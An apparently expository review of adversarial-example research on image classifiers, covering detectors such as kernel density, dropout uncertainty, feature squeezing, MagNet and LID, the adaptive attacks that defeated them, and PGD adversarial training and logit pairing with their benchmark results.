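Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to an early layer of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They kept the classifier's weights fixed, made adversarial examples from its training images, and trained the detector to distinguish these from the originals. It caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA.

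Principal component analysis replaces the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit with 784 weighted sums, called components, ordered from most to least variable across the training images. The last components hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits have much larger values in these components than clean digits do, and used the difference to detect them.

Grosse and colleagues used a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of images. They shuffled the images between the sets many times to check whether chance alone would produce so large a distance. Because the test compares sets, it can't determine whether a single image is adversarial.

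Kernel density estimation can. It uses the output h(x) of the network's last hidden layer, which depends more on what an image shows than on its exact pixels. If the network gives x the label t, and X_t is the set of training images with that label, the density is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Feinman and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than clean images, so their detector flags any image whose density is below a threshold. The density is based on a sum over training images, in which a training image at distance σ adds 0.37 and one at distance 2σ adds 0.02.

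Their other detector runs the network L times with dropout switched on and measures how much the probabilities F_r(x) vary between runs:

$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

If all the runs give the same output, U is 0. If half assign probability 1 to one class and half assign it to another, U is 0.5. According to Xu and colleagues, Feinman's group found that the runs often disagreed on adversarial images but rarely on clean ones. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST and flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits.

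### Three attackers and one objective

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker has to attack a copy trained on similar data and rely on the attack transferring to the original.

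In every setting they used their L2 attack from the year before, which minimizes the squared size of the change plus c times a loss ℓ that is low once the classifier gives the target label. To fool a detector network too, they merged both networks into a single function with one extra class. Let Z(x) be the classifier's N logits and D(x) the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Then

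$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z(x)_i & i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

Suppose the largest logit is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so G labels the input "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class scores 4, and G returns the classifier's label. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on G with a wrong class as the target, and any success fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because its values stay on the same scale as the logits, whereas no single value of c works well with softmax probabilities.

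Against kernel density, they added a penalty to ℓ instead:

$$\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-m,\;0\big)$$

Here m is the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of them. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusts it until the detector accepts it.

The merged function didn't work on the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. U depends on probabilities, so it brought back the problem of scale. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random dropout patterns and summed the attack's loss over the resulting networks. An image that gets the target label from all of them will probably get it under a new pattern too, which keeps U small. This version succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust to an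 informed attacker.

### How the ten detectors did

The table gives the results with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Distortions are average L2 changes, without and with the detector. False positives are clean images that the detector flags.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST: 98.5% detected | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST: 98% detected | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.31 |
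| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Components of the image (Hendrycks) | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only early components |
| First components only (Bhagoji) | No separate test | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers (Li), first stage | MNIST: 62% detected, 37% false positives; CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | No further attack needed |
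| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse) | Fails on both datasets | No further attack needed |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | MNIST: 75% detected; CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
| Blurring (Li) | MNIST: corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Several detectors failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A detector that catches 81% of adversarial inputs but also flags 28% of normal ones is useless where attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, it raises about 345 false alarms for every attack it catches. Some of these figures may understate how well the original detectors worked, because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten without the designers' code and found Metzen's very hard to train.

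Several of the methods looked more effective on MNIST than they really were. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST digit are almost always exactly zero, and the last principal components consist mostly of these pixels. An ordinary attack changes them slightly, and this was the difference Hendrycks and Gimpel had found. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and their adversarial versions showed no detectable difference in their principal components.

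Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so no threshold could separate them. Carlini and Wagner thought the method worked on MNIST because it amounts to comparing an image with its nearest training images, and earlier work had defended MNIST with a very similar classifier.

On MNIST, kernel density raised the required distortion most, enough that people begin to notice the changes. (Carlini and Wagner describe dropout's 3.68 as the largest, but their own figure for kernel density is higher.) On CIFAR-10, dropout did best by a wide margin, although the changes were still invisible. Dropout is harder to evade because the attacker doesn't know which units will be missing, so the example has to work on many slightly different networks, which is about as hard as making one that transfers. Carlini and Wagner considered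 dropout the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken.

Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. When the attacker and defender trained Grosse's network on separate halves of MNIST, 98% of the attacks transferred, with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for undefended networks. Against kernel density, an attacker with only 5% of the training data succeeded without extra distortion. Later attacks on detectors include *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

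### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues compared the network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. One way to simplify an image is to reduce its bit depth. To keep b bits per pixel value, one rounds

$$x_{\text{squeezed}}=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

With one bit, every value rounds to 0 or 1, so an attacker gains nothing by raising a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4. With three bits, there are eight levels spaced 1/7 apart. A change from 0.45 to 0.48 disappears because both values round to 3/7, but a change from 0.49 to 0.52 crosses a rounding boundary and grows from 0.03 to about 0.14.

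MNIST suits this method because most of its pixels are close to black or white. One-bit rounding lowered accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%, and raised accuracy on examples from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack from 0% to 100%. It did not help against their L0 attack, which changes a few pixels drastically. Against such attacks, Xu and colleagues used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, removing isolated specks. For color images, they added a third method that averages similar patches from a wider area.

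The detector's score is the largest difference between the network's probabilities F for the original and for any of the squeezed copies:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\max_j\|F(x)-F(x_{\text{squeezed},j})\|_1$$

The score is 0 if the outputs are identical and 2 if the network is certain both times but of different classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded it. Against attackers unaware of the defense, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It did worst against FGSM, one of the oldest attacks, catching only 21% of its successful examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's larger changes survive the squeezing.

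They didn't recommend rounding as a defense by itself. An attacker could submit an image that looks uniformly gray, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and one-bit rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The detector would catch this because rounding would completely change the network's output.

### Combining weak defenses

In May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* reported that squeezing detected those attacks with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. In June, He, Wei and colleagues presented an adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). They wanted to know whether several weak defenses can combine into a strong one, and feature squeezing was a natural test because it combines rounding and smoothing, each of which seems to catch what the other misses.

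Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. He and colleagues therefore attacked the network without the rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded image was misclassified too. They repeated this from random starting points and kept the smallest change that worked. Against the full detector, they followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed image together, and accepted only images that scored below the threshold. They used up to 100 test images per dataset and succeeded on all of them. The table gives the average L2 distortion.

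| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which is odd. An image that passes the combined detector must get nearly the same output with and without rounding, so it will usually defeat rounding too. The attack on rounding alone probably missed smaller changes because it could find them only by luck. The CIFAR-10 examples also had a lower average score (0.168) than the clean images they came from (0.225).

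Two other combinations did no better. Abbasi and Gagné had trained a general classifier alongside specialists that each covered only some of the classes, on the theory that an attacker can't fool them all at once. On MNIST, He and colleagues fooled the general classifier and every relevant specialist with a distortion of 2.50. They also combined the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman, so that an image had to pass all three. On CIFAR-10, this raised the required distortion from 0.11 to 0.18.

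They attributed this to adversarial examples transferring between the detectors. Of the examples made to evade Metzen's detector, 92% also evaded Feinman's kernel density detector and 51% evaded Gong's. Examples made to evade Feinman's detector transferred much less often, evading the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. But an attacker who knows all three detectors can target whichever is strictest at each step of the attack.

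Xu and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by running the adaptive attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The untargeted version succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, a common maximum for MNIST. They were right that an attack needs a limit, as many of the unlimited examples looked plainly suspicious. But they applied the limit only after the attack had finished, and an attack that respects it throughout its search would probably do better. Choosing the rounding threshold at random reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68% to 17%, but success rose to about 47% when they let the attacker optimize against three thresholds at once.

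*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later showed that stronger settings of existing attacks could evade the combined detector with little visible distortion. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues say feature squeezing works against attackers who don't adapt to it.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) combined detection with cleaning in *MagNet*. They assumed that natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce images near that surface well and others badly. MagNet's autoencoders therefore needed no adversarial examples for training, unlike Gu and Rigazio's main autoencoder.

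The detector rejects an image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − a(x)‖ is above a threshold, where a(x) is the autoencoder's output. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector flagged at most 0.1% of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10, they added a second check that compares the classifier's probabilities for x and a(x) using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the image passes, the reformer replaces x with a(x) as the classifier's input.

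Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled if MagNet either rejected it or classified it correctly. Against attackers who knew only the classifier, MagNet handled at least 99% of the examples from nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and 92% of those from the tenth, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. On CIFAR-10 it handled between 76% and 100%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The reformer can correct low-confidence examples because they lie close to the surface, while the detector catches high-confidence ones (made with a large κ), which lie farther away.

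They conceded that an attacker with MagNet's parameters could defeat it, and found that such attacks on the reformer always worked. Their remedy came from cryptography, where secrecy depends on a randomly chosen key. They trained eight autoencoders a₁ to a₈ together and rewarded them for differing from one another:

$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,a_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(a_i(x),\tfrac18\sum_j a_j(x)\Big)$$

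MSE is the mean squared error, and α sets how much the differences count. MagNet then picks one of the eight at random for each use. Meng and Chen called the attacker in this setting gray-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for one of MagNet's eight autoencoders fooled it every time it used that autoencoder, but MagNet classified more than 90% of them correctly when it used any other. When it chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%, the average of seven results near 92% and one of zero. The attacker in this test targeted a single autoencoder, although Meng and Chen themselves wrote that a real attacker would have to fool the whole collection.

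Six months later, an attack did that without access to the collection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for the smallest change that fooled all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\big(a_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The middle term is the usual classifier loss, computed on each reformed image. The last term is zero when every detector score D_j is below its threshold τ_j. The attackers made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that the examples would pass the defender's detectors by a margin. The examples transferred to MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

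Choosing an autoencoder at random failed as a defense because independently trained autoencoders are similar, unlike random cryptographic keys. An image that fools 32 of them will very likely fool another. Carlini and Wagner advised testing claims of gray-box security with examples made on a copy of the defense. They also broke APE-GAN, one of several cleaners built on generative models, by applying the ordinary attack to the cleaner and classifier together.

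Even the weaker claim, about attackers who don't know about MagNet, didn't hold in general. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) crafted adversarial examples against an undefended network while keeping the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to the input) small. These examples easily got past MagNet on both datasets.

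### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a different measure of an image's surroundings. Kernel density depends on how close the neighbors are. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly their number grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbors, the data there behave like a two-dimensional surface, and if it takes in eight times as many, like a three-dimensional one. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest neighbors, the estimate is

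$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1.7. Four at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give about 15, because their distances are nearly equal, as they are for most neighbors in a high-dimensional space. An attack can push an image in any direction in pixel space, so Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to leave the low-dimensional region of clean images and have higher estimates.

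They computed the estimate at every layer of the network, using neighbors from a random batch of 100 clean images, and trained a simple classifier on the results. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial example higher than a random image that isn't adversarial. Their AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 was 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for kernel density and dropout uncertainty combined. A detector trained only on a one-step gradient attack still reached 93.3% on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

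Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID estimate to the objective. Against the full detector, it failed on every image in all three datasets. This does not show that the detector is robust, because the attack's search must have been faulty. The objective penalized large changes but did not forbid them, so the attack could always have succeeded by turning the image into a clean picture of something else.

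Athalye and colleagues got past the detector without adapting their attack to it. They made high-confidence examples on the undefended classifier and reported that the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5% at ε = 0.031. Ma and colleagues had used the attacks' default settings and left variations in confidence for future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the measure was also ineffective on examples transferred from another network.

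Ma and colleagues had described their detector as a proof of concept. They wrote in their paper that their main goal was to characterize adversarial examples, not to offer "a pure defense method", and they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended the detector as a defense.

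## Training on many-step attacks, 2017 to 2018

Most detectors had failed against attackers who knew about them, and adversarial training on one-step attacks protected networks mainly from one-step attacks. In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT used a stronger attack for adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they trained networks on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly when an attacker with full access to the network could change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Stronger attacks have since lowered that figure by less than two percentage points.

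### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks to minimize the ideal measure of robustness itself, the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of all changes the budget permits. The attacker chooses δ to solve the inner maximization, and the defender chooses θ to solve the outer minimization. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945.

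Much of the earlier work fits this formula. For example, training on FGSM examples solves the inner problem by treating the loss as linear. If training succeeds completely, so that the loss is low for every permitted change, no attack within the budget can work, including attacks not yet invented. But guaranteeing this requires knowing the true maximum of the loss, which an attack may fail to find.

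It isn't obvious how to update the weights even when the worst image is known, because changing the weights can also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, resolves this for smooth functions. If δ* is the single worst change, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The defender can therefore hold the worst image fixed and train on it as if it were an ordinary image. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only approximate maxima. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

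### How projected gradient descent works

PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value that has gone beyond the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin's basic iterative method is nearly the same, but it starts from the original image.

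An image with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose its pixel values are (0.50, 0.20) and the budget is ε = 0.10, so the first pixel can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. Let the loss in this region be

$$L(x_1,x_2)=12x_1+100\,(x_1-0.54)(x_2-0.20)$$

which is 6.0 at the original image. With a step size of 0.06 and a random start at (0.52, 0.13), PGD proceeds as follows:

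1. The gradient at the starting point is (5, −2), so the first pixel goes up and the second goes down, to (0.58, 0.07). The second value is too low, and the projection moves it to 0.10. The loss is now 6.56.
2. The gradient at (0.58, 0.10) is (2, 4), so both pixels go up, to (0.64, 0.16). The projection reduces the first to 0.60, and the loss is 6.96.

Three more steps take the attack to (0.60, 0.30), where the loss reaches its maximum of 7.8. FGSM would use only the gradient (12, −4) at the original image and move in one step to (0.60, 0.10). The loss would rise to 6.6, a third of the possible increase. FGSM lowers the second pixel, but once the first pixel exceeds 0.54, raising the second pixel increases the loss.

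### PGD as a stand-in for other attacks

Training on PGD examples would offer little protection if every new attack found images with much higher loss than PGD does. Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's results depend on its starting point. They ran it 20 times per image from random points and found that the loss rose quickly and leveled off at similar values. For five test images, they used 100,000 random starts each. The final losses clustered closely, without outliers, and were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

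The runs ended at different images, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the changes they had made were nearly at right angles to one another. So the loss had many separate local maxima of about the same height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher ones, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which usually assumes an attacker with limited computing power.

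They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses. If one starting point in a million leads to such a maximum, 100,000 random starts will miss it about 90% of the time. The conjecture also leaves out attacks that don't use gradients. The clustering was found in the networks they examined and may not hold for networks trained differently.

The networks might also have learned to give PGD unhelpful gradients, as networks trained on one-step attacks had done with FGSM. PGD would then find low losses from every starting point, just as it would on a robust network, so the attack results were a better check. More steps did more damage than fewer, and attacks using the network's own gradients did more damage than transferred ones, as one would expect if the gradients were useful to an attacker.

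### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The training attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the best networks under several attacks. The transferred attacks come from a second network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the same way.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
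|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest transferred PGD | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

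On MNIST, part of the robustness came from thresholding pixel values. In the first layer of the trained network, only 3 of the 32 filters were active, and each had a single nonzero weight, so the layer did little more than set pixel values below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, raising a black pixel to 0.3 has no effect. Xu's one-bit rounding had worked on MNIST for the same reason. But thresholding wasn't enough by itself. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

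They also argued that robustness needs larger networks. A simple boundary may separate the images of two classes, but separating the regions of permitted changes around those images takes a more complicated one. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Such small networks became accurate with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they learned to give every image the same label.

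The table shows how network size affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The wide network had ten times as many filters in most layers.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
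| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 2.1, so on CIFAR-10 it mostly reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD, whatever their size. They were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a pattern Kurakin had attributed to label leaking.

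### Public challenges and later attacks

The MIT group invited other researchers to attack its networks. It published the training code and architecture but kept the target networks' weights secret until late 2017. It then opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

According to the MNIST contest's page, *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the best black-box attack left the network with 92.76% accuracy. An entry from Tramèr that ran PGD on three adversarially trained copies of the network left 93.54%. The first attack on the white-box leaderboard, PGD from 50 random starts, left 89.62%. By August 2021, the best white-box attack had reduced this to 88.00%. The organizers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

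In the CIFAR-10 contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), no black-box entry beat the organizers' first attack, which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. Accuracy under white-box attack had fallen from 47.04% to 44.71% by August 2018.

Athalye and colleagues included Mądry and colleagues' method in their 2018 retest and measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients and did not invalidate any of the original claims. They also noted that the original evaluation had already included all the checks they recommended for detecting such gradients.

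Later tests used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on it, lists the original CIFAR-10 network with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. In late 2020 it ranked 29th, and the leading network had 65.87% robust accuracy. Four newer defenses, published in 2019 and 2020, ranked below it with robust accuracies under 2%.

The original network is now well behind the leaders. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 networks for the same budget, which date from 2018 to 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, about nine points above the original's. The best network had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that modifies a network after adversarial training. The technique removes small deviations of a feature from its average value before each activation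 function, so that an attacker can't use them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead puts a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) in first place. Both networks use the same very large architecture, WideResNet-94-16.

### What the robustness costs

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a seven-step attack takes roughly seven or eight times as much computation as ordinary training. This extra computation was manageable for small images but a serious obstacle on ImageNet.

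The computation that many-step training requires has led researchers back to one-step training, with precautions against the failure that Mądry and colleagues had observed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a one-step method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The original PGD-trained network, which was larger, scored 44.04%. The only better result in that comparison came from a many-step method that needed several times as much computation.

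Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on these images fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with PGD training. The gap has since narrowed, but Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks still averaged 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Over all robust networks, the average loss relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes.

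The objective also covers only the changes in S. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Shifting a digit by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1.0 in L∞, so the training provides no assurance about the shifted image, even though any person would still read it correctly. Athalye and colleagues cited a 2017 finding by Sharma and Chen that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

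Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network resisted L2 attacks, with fairly good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. There is reason to doubt this, because Goodfellow's 4 and 9 showed that an L2 change well below 4.5 can turn one digit into another, and Mądry and colleagues wrote that changes this large could confuse people. The threshold in the network's first layer may explain the result. A black pixel has no effect on the output until it passes the threshold, so its gradient is zero and PGD gets no signal to raise it. An L∞ budget of 0.3 may be too small to raise a black pixel past the threshold anyway, but an L2 budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels white (√20 ≈ 4.47). An attack that doesn't rely on the gradient could find such changes.

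Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on images altered in ways that no attacker chose. The *RobustBench* documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, compares four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks with L∞ adversarial training classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy over the benchmark's full set of corruptions.

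*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but says it scales poorly to large models, transfers poorly to other threat models and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Mądry and colleagues had not tried ImageNet, and Kurakin's earlier attempt to train on iterative attacks there had produced no robustness. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported PGD training on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Training took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. They used a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which they found worked better than adversarial images alone.

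By itself, this raised accuracy against white-box attacks only to 3.9%. Kannan and colleagues thought that ordinary adversarial training left out useful information. It teaches the network that a cat and an altered picture of that cat belong to the same class, but not that they are two versions of one picture. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty when their logits differ. For m images x⁽ⁱ⁾ and their adversarial versions x̃⁽ⁱ⁾, the quantity to minimize is

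$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\Big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\,f(\tilde x^{(i)};\theta)\Big)$$

where J is the adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the distance D they used an L2 loss. Suppose the logits are (8, 2, 1) for a clean image and (5, 4, 1) for the altered one. The label is the same, but the sum of squared differences is 9 + 4 + 0 = 13, so training pulls the two outputs together. Na's cascade training had used a similar penalty on the layer just before the logits.

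The improvement on small datasets was modest. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4%, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it rose from 44.4% to 46.9%. The improvement on ImageNet was much larger. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks tested, all of which were targeted and had a budget of 16/255.

| Training | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
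|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7% | not given |
| One-step (Kurakin) | 1.5% | not given |
| Ensemble (Tramèr) | 1.3% | 47.1% |
| PGD on mixed images | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| ALP | 27.9% | 46.7% |

A different architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP. Clean accuracy was about 72%. Kannan and colleagues also used an ALP network to attack the ensemble-trained network and reduced its black-box accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where their robust network had 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples made with an ordinary network but 64.2% on those made with another robust network.

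The attacks in these ImageNet tests took at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues noted that they had no proof of robustness and that other researchers might develop attacks against their work. Other researchers did so four months later, using an existing kind of attack.

### More steps and more starting points

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet network released with the ALP code. Accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps in the supplied evaluation program from 20 to 100. They then ran their own standard version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, with the same budget of 16/255. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

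Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom's group that the published figures came from other networks that they had not released. The attack therefore broke the released network but did not test the one behind the 27.9% figure. Still, the published tests used even fewer steps than the program's default, so they give little reason to trust that figure.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to get out of this region, but it still found a misclassified image. They also objected that ALP departed from the min-max objective in two ways. It trained partly on clean images, and on ImageNet it used targeted attacks, which look for an image that the model assigns to one particular wrong class instead of the image with the highest loss. Kannan and colleagues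 had justified using targeted attacks by citing Athalye's advice to do so on ImageNet, but that advice was meant for attackers. For a defense, resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker claim than resisting untargeted ones.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested whether adversarial logit pairing helps when the attacker searches thoroughly. They also tested two other methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Kannan and colleagues had reported that logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, with little more computation than ordinary training.

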